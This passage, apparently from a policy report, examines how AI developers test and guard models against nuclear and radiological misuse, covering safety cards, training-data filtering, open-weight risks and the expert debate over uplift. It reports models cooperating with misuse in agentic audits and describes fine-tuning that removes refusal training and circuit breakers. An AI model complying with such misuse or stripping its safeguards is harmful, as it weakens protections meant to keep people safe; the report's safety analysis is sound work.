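The Grok 4.20 card also shows a drawback of relying on instructions. In an automated audit, the model cooperated with misuse in 18 per cent of scenarios where it acted as an agent, and in 32 per cent when the system prompt encouraged misuse. For Grok 4, both figures were 16 per cent. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model's better obedience to system prompts. That obedience makes harmful instructions more effective as well as protective ones, which matters if a customer can write the system prompt. The audit covered misuse in general, so the rates for nuclear requests could be different.

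Grok 4.20's card has a section headed "CBRN" with six tests, five in biology and one in chemistry. In the old card, xAI said that it had not evaluated radiological or nuclear capabilities. The new card omits that statement, so xAI is less candid about the same gap in testing, which readers now have to infer from the list of tests. xAI's June 2026 framework promised filters for CBRN topics, and the company may since have extended its filters to nuclear requests.

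### What a reader can check

None of the companies publishes its nuclear or radiological questions, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests. Outsiders can run most of the biology and chemistry benchmarks, but usually only on the public version of a model, with its safeguards in place.

| Model | Nuclear and radiological testing reported | Testers | Published finding | Stated protection for these subjects |
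|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Both | Google's experts and unnamed outsiders | "Moderate" misuse potential, without significant uplift | CBRN protections, not broken down by subject |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Only within CBRN | Not named | One combined result, below the alert threshold | CBRN protections, not broken down by subject |
| Nova Premier, July 2025 | None in Amazon's paper | Nemesys, on biology | None | General refusals and content filters |
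| Nova 2.0 Lite, January 2026 | Both | Nemesys | Radiological uplift; nuclear below the threshold | Filters and monitoring, strengthened after the radiological finding |
| Grok 4, August 2025 | Neither | None | None | Instructions in the system prompt, with general safety training |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Neither | None | None | Training to refuse |

Amazon's account of Nova 2.0 Lite is the most convincing of these, even though it is only a paragraph long. Amazon names the testers, gives a rough number of participants and reports that the study found radiological uplift. That finding shows the study could detect a problem, which makes its reassuring nuclear result easier to believe. Google describes the nuclear answers in more detail, which shows that its conclusion depends on how much was already on the web.

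xAI offers no nuclear results to check, but one of its safeguards is unusually open. When it released Grok 4, it said that it published the system prompts for its consumer products, so anyone could read the instructions the model received. Its filters are sensibly not public, but this means that outsiders can inspect the weaker protection more easily than the stronger one.

Published numbers also let readers catch mistakes. xAI says in the Grok 4.20 card that the model did worse than humans on a genetic cloning test, but the card's table shows the model scoring 67 per cent and humans 60 per cent. Google and Amazon could publish comparable figures for their nuclear and radiological tests without releasing any questions or answers. These could include the number of questions, the average expert rating and the difference in performance between people with and without the model.

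## Open-weight models and removing nuclear knowledge from training data

Google, Amazon and xAI can filter nuclear requests because those requests reach their models through systems the companies control. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot filter their requests or suspend their account. Researchers have therefore tried removing dangerous knowledge from the training data so that models don't learn it. This has worked well for biology in small models, but no one appears to have published a test of it on nuclear knowledge.

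### What survives a download

A developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but users can run the model without it. Account monitoring doesn't work either, because the developer never sees the conversations. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer can't recall or fix them. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers can add their own filters, which helps against users who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves.

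Refusal training changes a model's weights, so its effects remain when the weights are released, but further training can undo them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and the retrained model kept its general abilities. Refusal training mostly teaches a model to withhold information, so the information is still in the weights after the refusals are gone.

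Attempts to make safeguards harder to undo have had limited success. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that existing techniques fail within several hundred steps of retraining or fewer, where a step is one adjustment of the model's parameters. One of the stronger techniques, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when they retrained the model, even on harmless, unrelated text. A business that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

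### The "Deep Ignorance" study

O'Brien and colleagues work mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the full data for one model and removed documents on hazardous biology from the data for the others.

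The full filter worked in three steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
2. Software searched every training document for those terms. More than 90 per cent of documents passed at this step and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, read the rest and decided which to remove.

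In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search caught, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A milder version used the classifier on the data for the last stage of training, which cut the share removed at that stage to about 5 per cent. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train a model.

The researchers measured the result with the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of harmless questions that cover knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this benchmark, against 25 per cent for guessing at random, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never sees the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models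 did about as well as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on hazardous biology text. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining the models on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge.

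That is a large improvement on a low starting point. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training text, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good retraining text would be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's questions and document collections, which are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

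Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still reason about text that was not in their training data. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined retraining with supplied text.

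The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The idea has some appeal for weapons because OpenAI's red teamers found that GPT-4's mistakes could have delayed an attacker.

O'Brien, one of the study's lead researchers, has since warned against relying on its main result. O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

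### Anthropic's CBRN filter

Anthropic has tried filtering training data for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score each training document for such content and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and the other on the unfiltered data.

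At the highlighted threshold, filtering reduced accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Assuming it guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer, the model could answer about 12 of every 100 questions without filtering and 8 with it. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly.

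This is a modest effect on a model that had little relevant knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining could restore the lost knowledge, leaving that to future work.

The filter covered nuclear and radiological weapons, but few, if any, of the test questions did. The harmful questions came from WMDP, which has sets on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but no nuclear set. Chen and colleagues report no separate nuclear result, and their closest check for unwanted side effects was also in chemistry and biology. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the filter removed knowledge of nuclear weapons or damaged knowledge of nuclear power.

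The researchers' results also suggest that a nuclear filter could do well on synthetic documents but fail on real training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of several classifiers at sorting synthetic documents, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. When the researchers used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. The classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA also performed worse on real conversations than on synthetic prompts.

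| Study | Material removed or reduced | Subjects tested | Effect on hazardous knowledge | Did the knowledge return after retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology | Biology | Close to chance on the harder test | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps |
| Chen and colleagues | All four CBRN subjects | WMDP questions, with no separate nuclear result | Lead over chance fell by a third | Not tested |
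| Wallace and colleagues | Some CBRN material removed; several biology datasets roughly halved | Biology and cybersecurity | No substantial effect from the halving | No separate test |

### Would filtering work for nuclear knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness. Much of the detailed knowledge specific to nuclear weapons consists of such precise facts. Secrecy has also kept a lot of it off the internet, so a developer would have fewer documents to find.

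Filtering has less to offer if the most dangerous details are not in the training data to begin with. A capable model might also work some of them out from physics that nobody would want to delete. Anthropic describes GRAM, an experimental way of controlling access to a model's riskier abilities, but acknowledges that some abilities with both harmful and legitimate uses may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Abilities related to nuclear weapons seem a likely example.

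Keywords would also be a poor guide to what to remove. "Uranium", "reactor" and "isotope" appear in engineering textbooks, cancer research and news about Iran. A filter as blunt as the strictest one in the biology study would probably remove much of all three. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering hurt harmless chemistry and biology most, and the equivalent losses from nuclear filtering would be in reactor engineering and nuclear medicine.

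A developer might build a better filter by adapting the NNSA's nuclear risk indicators to sort documents instead of conversations. Outsiders would have trouble checking the result, however. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the biology documents they had filtered out. A collection of nuclear documents would be even more sensitive, and US officials might classify it.

Filtering also helps less with some threats than with others. A state programme can supply its own technical documents, either in the prompt or through retraining. Someone planning a theft or sabotage would mostly need information about a particular site, and experts in the Frontier Model Forum's workshops worried about models combining public documents that contain such information. An attacker can give those documents to a filtered model as easily as to any other. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person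 who can find such a text can also read it without a model, which limits the uplift. This argument is reasonable for a single paper but weaker for thousands of pages of licensing records.

A developer could remove explicit discussion of dirty bombs from training data with little loss to anyone, but hospitals and factories need much of the surrounding knowledge about radioactive sources. Filtering therefore looks most useful against a non-state group that wants to build a crude nuclear device and has no expert documents of its own.

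Filtering out nuclear knowledge is still worth testing. A developer could train two small models, one without documents about nuclear weapons, and give both the 222-question exam that Jake Hecla wrote for OpenAI, along with an ordinary test of reactor engineering and radiology. O'Brien and colleagues have released their code and models, so much of the preparatory work is done. If filtering lowered scores on both tests, developers would know not to rely on it for this subject.

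### What open-weight developers disclose

Before training gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025, OpenAI removed "certain harmful data" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o and focused on hazardous biology. Neither source includes a figure for how much nuclear data OpenAI removed.

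Because attackers can retrain an open-weight model, OpenAI took the unusual step of retraining the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, imitating an adversary with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. It did this for biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where it thought retraining could plausibly take the model to the High threshold. The retrained versions stayed below that threshold. OpenAI had stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risk four months earlier, so its framework did not require the same tests for those subjects.

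Separately from the CBRN filter, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology. This is consistent with the EleutherAI result, because a model can often learn a fact from the half that remains. A developer's statement that it "reduced" sensitive data therefore offers little reassurance without a test.

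OpenAI also considered whether gpt-oss would add to the danger from existing open models. On most of the biology tests, a model from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI scored about as well, so OpenAI judged the added risk to be small. This comparison is relevant to a release decision, but if every developer reasons this way, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Neither document's account of the release decision includes such a comparison for nuclear knowledge.

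O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. Stella Biderman, who worked on the study, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about training data because of competition and copyright. Companies could still publish a model's scores on a nuclear exam before and after filtering despite these concerns.

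Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR compared in December 2025. CAISI, the US testing office now called CAISSI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). Its earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered a similar range, and neither evaluation tested for nuclear risks.

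CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models overall, a rough measure of how long safeguards on closed models can delay someone willing to wait for an open one. The delay may be shorter for nuclear knowledge, because nuclear questions probably have more in common with science tests than with hacking challenges, and DeepSeek's model was closer to its American rival on science. It scored 74 per cent on FrontierScience, a test of physics, chemistry and biology, against 79 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On hacking challenges it scored 32 per cent against 71 per cent.

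Open-weight models have started to catch up with closed ones at hacking, which matters for sabotage. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a newer Moonshot model was still well behind the best closed models, but in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could hack into a nuclear plant.

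### The White House's exemption for open models

In August 2026 the White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary framework for testing advanced AI before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House, the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it does not clearly define either condition. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

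The exemption looked uncertain from the start. On 4 August, the day officials presented the framework to companies, they said they were considering adding open-weight models to it, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the administration was preparing to include open-weight models once they reached the frontier.

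There appears to be no public confirmation that the change took effect. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by 9 September a coalition from the left and right was calling for the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

The case for light restrictions on open models is mostly economic. In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that open models let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices. That is a good argument against banning these models, but a weaker one against testing them first. Pre-release testing matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if someone finds a problem later.

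Even if the framework included open models, it would have two gaps. First, it depends on voluntary cooperation, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that its designers did not have Chinese developers in mind, even though they make many of the best open models. Second, the executive order behind the framework concerns hacking, so neither open nor closed models would be tested for nuclear risks under it.

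For nuclear risk, the NNSA could do much of the testing without the framework. It needs Anthropic's help to run Claude on a classified system, but anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, so NNSA staff could copy the model onto a secure machine, retrain it and ask it any question. A 2024 Biden memorandum, since rescinded, told the Department of Energy to prepare for such tests, but there is no public record of the NNSA carrying one out. Testing a model after release could not undo the release, but the people who guard nuclear sites could learn from the test what attackers can already get from the model.

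## The dispute over how much AI could help a weapons builder

Classifiers, data filters and government tests are worthwhile only if an AI model could give a weapons builder real help, and some experts doubt that it could. They argue that weapons science is old and partly public, that the main obstacles are obtaining nuclear material and industrial capacity, and that models were not trained on the classified details that would make them useful. Most of the published criticism dates from 2024 and 2025, and AI has since improved a great deal at the kind of reasoning the critics thought it lacked.

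### The sceptical case

The science behind the first nuclear weapons dates from the 1940s, and a good library holds much of it. A model that explains it adds little for anyone who can read a textbook. But the science is only partly public. Zhang and Henderson report that after the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips designed a weapon on paper from public sources in 1976, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Officials evidently thought his arrangement of public facts should be secret, and language models are good at arranging public facts.

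North Korea is a good example of why material and industry matter more than advice. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006, sixteen years before ChatGPT, using plutonium from its own reactor. A poor, isolated state can therefore build a bomb without AI, though AI might still have helped North Korea finish sooner, employ fewer scientists or hide more of the work.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, has argued the point about missing data most forcefully. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) says that the neural networks behind today's models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". It calls fears about CBRN weapons hypothetical and says they have distracted policymakers from the AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and targeting.

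Khlaaf applied the argument to Anthropic's nuclear classifier in an October 2025 WIRED article. She argued that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear information, the NNSA's tests could not show much, because a harmless result might only mean that the model lacked that information. A classifier built on such tests, she said, would protect against very little. She is right that a harmless result would be ambiguous, but neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has said that the tests produced one.

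Bajema and Zarka found some support for the sceptics among specialists. Their year-long study, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, included a survey in which 20 to 42 people answered each main nuclear question. Respondents broadly agreed that AI was "an accelerator, not an equaliser", much like the Frontier Model Forum's "accelerant". Across all types of weapon, they expected AI to help most in the near term with planning, operational support and disinformation. Most agreed that AI could help a user with good data to design nuclear weapons, particularly through simulation, but they expected only small gains in manufacturing. The respondents, mostly from the United States and allied countries, were giving opinions about AI as it stood in 2025, and Bajema and Zarka did not test a model.

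Other specialists have been more worried. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists a greater danger of nuclear proliferation and terrorism among its three main risks, though it does not present this as a consensus. Bajema and Zarka also disagree with Khlaaf's view that policymakers worry too much about CBRN weapons. They think the focus on biology may have left nuclear risks neglected.

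### Giving AI companies nuclear data

If models are harmless because they lack sensitive data, supplying that data would be the dangerous step. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn that AI companies are already asking for it. Several firms want to use language models to draft licence applications for nuclear plants, which, according to a Microsoft proposal, would require current, project-specific data as well as old licensing documents. Guerra and Khlaaf also object to OpenAI's partnership with the US national laboratories on nuclear weapons security. They fear that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data would retain some of it, which attackers could then extract, and that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or control their misuse.

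The biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support this concern. Their filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the relevant text was in the prompt. Sensitive documents could therefore make a model more dangerous whether a company trained on them or a user pasted them into a prompt.

The objection applies less to the NNSA's work with Anthropic, which gave the company only general guidance and the unclassified list of indicators. The list reveals which subjects worry the government, but it reveals far less than weapons data would. Using secrets as inputs also does not always give them to the AI provider, although Guerra and Khlaaf suggest it does. A laboratory can run a model on an isolated government network, where the provider never sees the questions. The risk is much greater if the provider later trains on the material or runs the service on its own computers.

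Khlaaf's remaining complaint is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) contrast today's AI companies with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr believed that in a democracy, technologists should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

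AI companies mostly do both. OpenAI decided for itself to stop tracking nuclear risk, and Anthropic decided to drop it from its voluntary policy. This criticism holds whatever the models can do, and it would be stronger if they turned out to be dangerous.

### Anthropic's reply and Stephenson's middle position

Anthropic answered in the same WIRED article that safeguards should be in place before the risk arrives. When it announced the classifier, it had written that it needed to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as its models became more capable.

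This is a reasonable answer to the claim that current models are harmless. The classifier took months of work with a government agency, and a company that waited for proof of danger would have to start that work after the dangerous model was already on sale. The burden of monitoring is also small compared with the harm it might prevent. But the same reasoning could justify a safeguard against almost any imaginable danger, so Anthropic still needs to explain why this danger deserves the effort. The answer is also less convincing because Anthropic removed its nuclear threshold in February 2026, when its models were improving quickly, which is odd if safeguards should come before the risk.

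Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists took a position between the two in the WIRED article. He thought AI might help someone combine technical information scattered across many publications, even if no single publication was dangerous. He also wanted companies to say more about the risk model behind their safeguards, meaning who they expect to misuse the AI, how it would help them, and how that help would lead to harm.

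His second point would resolve much of the argument. Khlaaf mostly discusses what a model knows, while Anthropic talks about what future models might do, and neither identifies a particular weapons builder. A stated risk model would let outsiders check each step. If Anthropic was worried about a terrorist group, for example, it would have to explain where the group would get its fissile material. If it was worried about a government, it would have to explain why that government would use Claude when it could run an open-weight model in private.

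### A simulation of hidden weapons programmes

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, examine a danger that gets little attention in the argument over chatbots, a government that uses AI to help build a bomb in secret. Their paper, in the journal *Risk Analysis*, simulates a race between two quantities over ten years:

- **Hiding ability** is how well a state can keep a weapons programme secret. It grows with "proliferation-enabling technologies", such as AI, 3D printing and simulation software.
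- **Detection ability** is how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can find such a programme. It grows with "detection-enhancing technologies", such as better satellites and software that spots suspicious trade.

Hiding and detection are scores on an abstract scale. Hiding starts at 20 and detection at 50, because Allison and Herzog think detection has a clear lead today. Hiding then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, at one of three growth rates. These correspond to doubling every three years ("Limited AI"), every 25 months ("Disruptive AI") or every seven months ("Transformative AI"). The slowest rate is based on the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, and the faster two on the recent pace of AI progress.

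Detection rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve it after a crisis. In the ordinary case, it gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In a "moonshot" case, where governments invest heavily, it gains 12 points in year one, 10 in year three and 10 in year six, reaching 82.

The simulation turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

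The gap is the hiding score minus the detection score. (An earlier equation in the paper has the sign reversed, but the published results match this version.) The 0.1 means that a secret programme always has at least a 10 per cent chance of discovery. The chance of detection drops sharply around the point where hiding overtakes detection, from 98 per cent when hiding is 10 points behind to 55 per cent when the scores are equal and 12 per cent when hiding is 10 points ahead.

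Finally, Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technologically advanced states could attempt a secret programme, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. That gives an average of 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years. Each year that hiding is ahead of detection therefore adds about 0.045 undetected attempts (0.05 × 0.9). This rule approximately reproduces all the basic results. The overtaking dates in the table follow from the paper's formulas.

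| Growth of hiding ability | Investment in detection | When hiding takes the lead | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | Ordinary | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | 16% |
| Limited AI | Moonshot | After year 10 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | Ordinary | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | 23% |
| Disruptive AI | Moonshot | Year 7.2 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Transformative AI | Ordinary | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | 33% |
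| Transformative AI | Moonshot | Year 1.4 | 0.39 | 32% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection can contain the risk if concealment technology improves at a moderate pace, but does little if that technology improves very fast. In that case they favour limits on the technology itself, including controls on model weights, and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

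They also run a version in which more states try when hiding has a large lead, raising the attempt rate to up to four times its starting level. In the Transformative AI case with ordinary detection, this raises the chance of at least one undetected attempt from 33 to 76 per cent. The moonshot lowers it to 59 per cent.

### Which results depend on the chosen inputs

Allison and Herzog say the simulation is a way to organise thinking, not a forecast. This caution is needed because several of the most striking results come from numbers they had to choose.

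The growth rate matters most. The two faster rates assume that a state's ability to hide a weapons programme improves about as fast as AI models do, which is close to the point in dispute. Better models might reduce the number of experts a state needs, but they don't halve the size of an enrichment plant every seven months. If hiding ability doubled every five years, detection would still be about six points ahead after a decade, even with ordinary investment. Someone who shares Khlaaf's view of AI could use that rate in the same formulas and find almost no danger.

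The moonshot's apparent success in the Limited AI case depends on when the simulation stops. The moonshot cuts the ten-year risk by 98 per cent, but hiding would overtake detection about four months after the ten years end. Hiding always overtakes detection eventually, because its score can rise to a ceiling of 120, while the best detection score is 82. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings from 100 to 140, all above 82. With a ceiling of 80, the upgraded detectors would have stayed ahead permanently once they reached 82.

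The 76 per cent figure relies heavily on a political guess about the size of the temptation effect. Adding this effect in the Transformative AI case multiplies the expected number of undetected attempts by about 3.6, whereas moving from Limited to Transformative AI without it multiplies the number by about 2.4. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that they based the effect's size on plausibility rather than precedent.

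Under the paper's own formula, raising safeguards' minimum chance of detecting a programme from 10 to 15 per cent would reduce the risk in the fastest cases by about 6 per cent, not by half as the paper claims. When hiding is far ahead of detection, the share of programmes that escape detection would fall only from 90 to 85 per cent.

In the simulation, inspectors also get just one chance to catch each programme, whereas real weapons programmes last for years and can be found late. If the 10 per cent minimum applied every year, a five-year programme would have at least a 41 per cent chance of discovery. But the simulation starts with detection almost certain, which seems too high given that inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991.

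The general argument remains that governments improve detection slowly, while commercial AI improves quickly whether or not anyone wants it to help with weapons. Companies train models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for those skills, some of which are also useful in a weapons programme. This is a good reason to improve detection early, but the simulation can't show how large the danger is.

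### Testing the premises against 2026 models

Khlaaf and colleagues' claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data no longer holds as a general statement. In November 2026, the computer scientist Andreas Maier described an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI that month, that settled how quickly computers can multiply large matrices. Many researchers had expected a different answer, so the model can't simply have repeated its training data. The same month, The Quantum Insider reported that a startup's research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved a long-open conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run.

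Lack of classified data is still a barrier, though a weaker one than it was in 2024, because models can now work out more for themselves. Reasoning alone can't replace secret test results. Weapon design calculations have to agree with how real materials behave under extreme conditions, and governments keep many of the best measurements secret. In mathematics, a model can try many ideas and discard the wrong ones because a computer can check a proof, but there is no public equivalent for weapon design. A model could therefore produce a sophisticated answer without any way to find out whether it was right.

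The premise that weapons science is old and partly public is less reassuring than it used to be. It was a good reason not to worry about a chatbot that repeated textbook physics. But a system that can read thousands of papers, find contradictions between them and work on the gaps for days can extract much more from the same public material. Stephenson raised this concern, and it is more serious now than it was then.

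Progress in AI has changed the material barrier least, because proofs and computer programs cannot produce plutonium. Bajema and Zarka wrote in 2025 that AI's role could expand dramatically if models mastered the basic laws of science, began to advance science on their own, or worked with robots that could do physical tasks. Models have now begun to advance science, at least in mathematics. But even a world-class researcher needs a laboratory, and a weapons programme also needs factories, fuel and a large workforce.

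### What AI could change for states

A state has the most to gain from these abilities because it can run experiments, feed the results to a model on its own computers and build what the model recommends. Bajema and Zarka's experts also thought that states with technical expertise and their own data would benefit most. AI could reduce the number of specialists a programme needs, and so the number of people who might defect or talk to a foreign intelligence service. It could also speed up simulation and help engineers find faults in production plants.

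How much AI advice would help depends on the state. Allison and Herzog describe ten or so countries as already knowing the whole nuclear fuel cycle. For these countries the main barrier is political, so better technical advice may make little difference. A poorer state with few scientists would learn more from a model but would have more industry to build. Countries in between, with some industry but too few experts, probably have the most to gain.

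States may also be slow to use what AI offers. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who argues that complexity, weak institutions and the need for hands-on skill have often kept states from using new technology in nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because so many people already use it at work. But familiarity with the software doesn't give anyone experience of handling plutonium. Bajema and Zarka point out that AI specialists and weapons scientists rarely work in the same teams.

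AI cannot remove the need for large sites, electricity, imported equipment and years of construction, all of which make a weapons program easier for inspectors to detect. Refusals and classifiers on commercial models offer little protection against a government, which can download an open-weight model and retrain it. Inspections, export controls and securing the strongest models' weights are more likely to help.

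### What AI could change for groups and individuals

A terrorist group has few experts, so a model could teach it more, but the group can't make fissile material and would have to steal or buy it. Several of Bajema and Zarka's experts said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers.

That was a fair description of a chatbot that answered one question at a time, but it is less true of a system that can plan a whole project, notice the user's misunderstandings and suggest fixes when something fails. The group would still have to do the physical work, with dangerous material and no chance to practise. The ability to plan a theft or hack into a facility's systems would probably matter more to such a group than better physics, because it could help them overcome the remaining barrier.

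The sceptical argument is weakest for radiological devices, which require neither fissile material nor classified data. A model's ability to do research-level mathematics adds almost nothing here, because the useful help is with planning, which models could already do. Amazon found radiological uplift from Nova 2.0 Lite, which was far from the most advanced model of its time. The remaining obstacles are obtaining a radioactive source, surviving the work and avoiding discovery. A model can't remove any of these, but careful planning could make each easier to overcome. Even the strongest safeguards on the newest models would not stop someone from using an older one.
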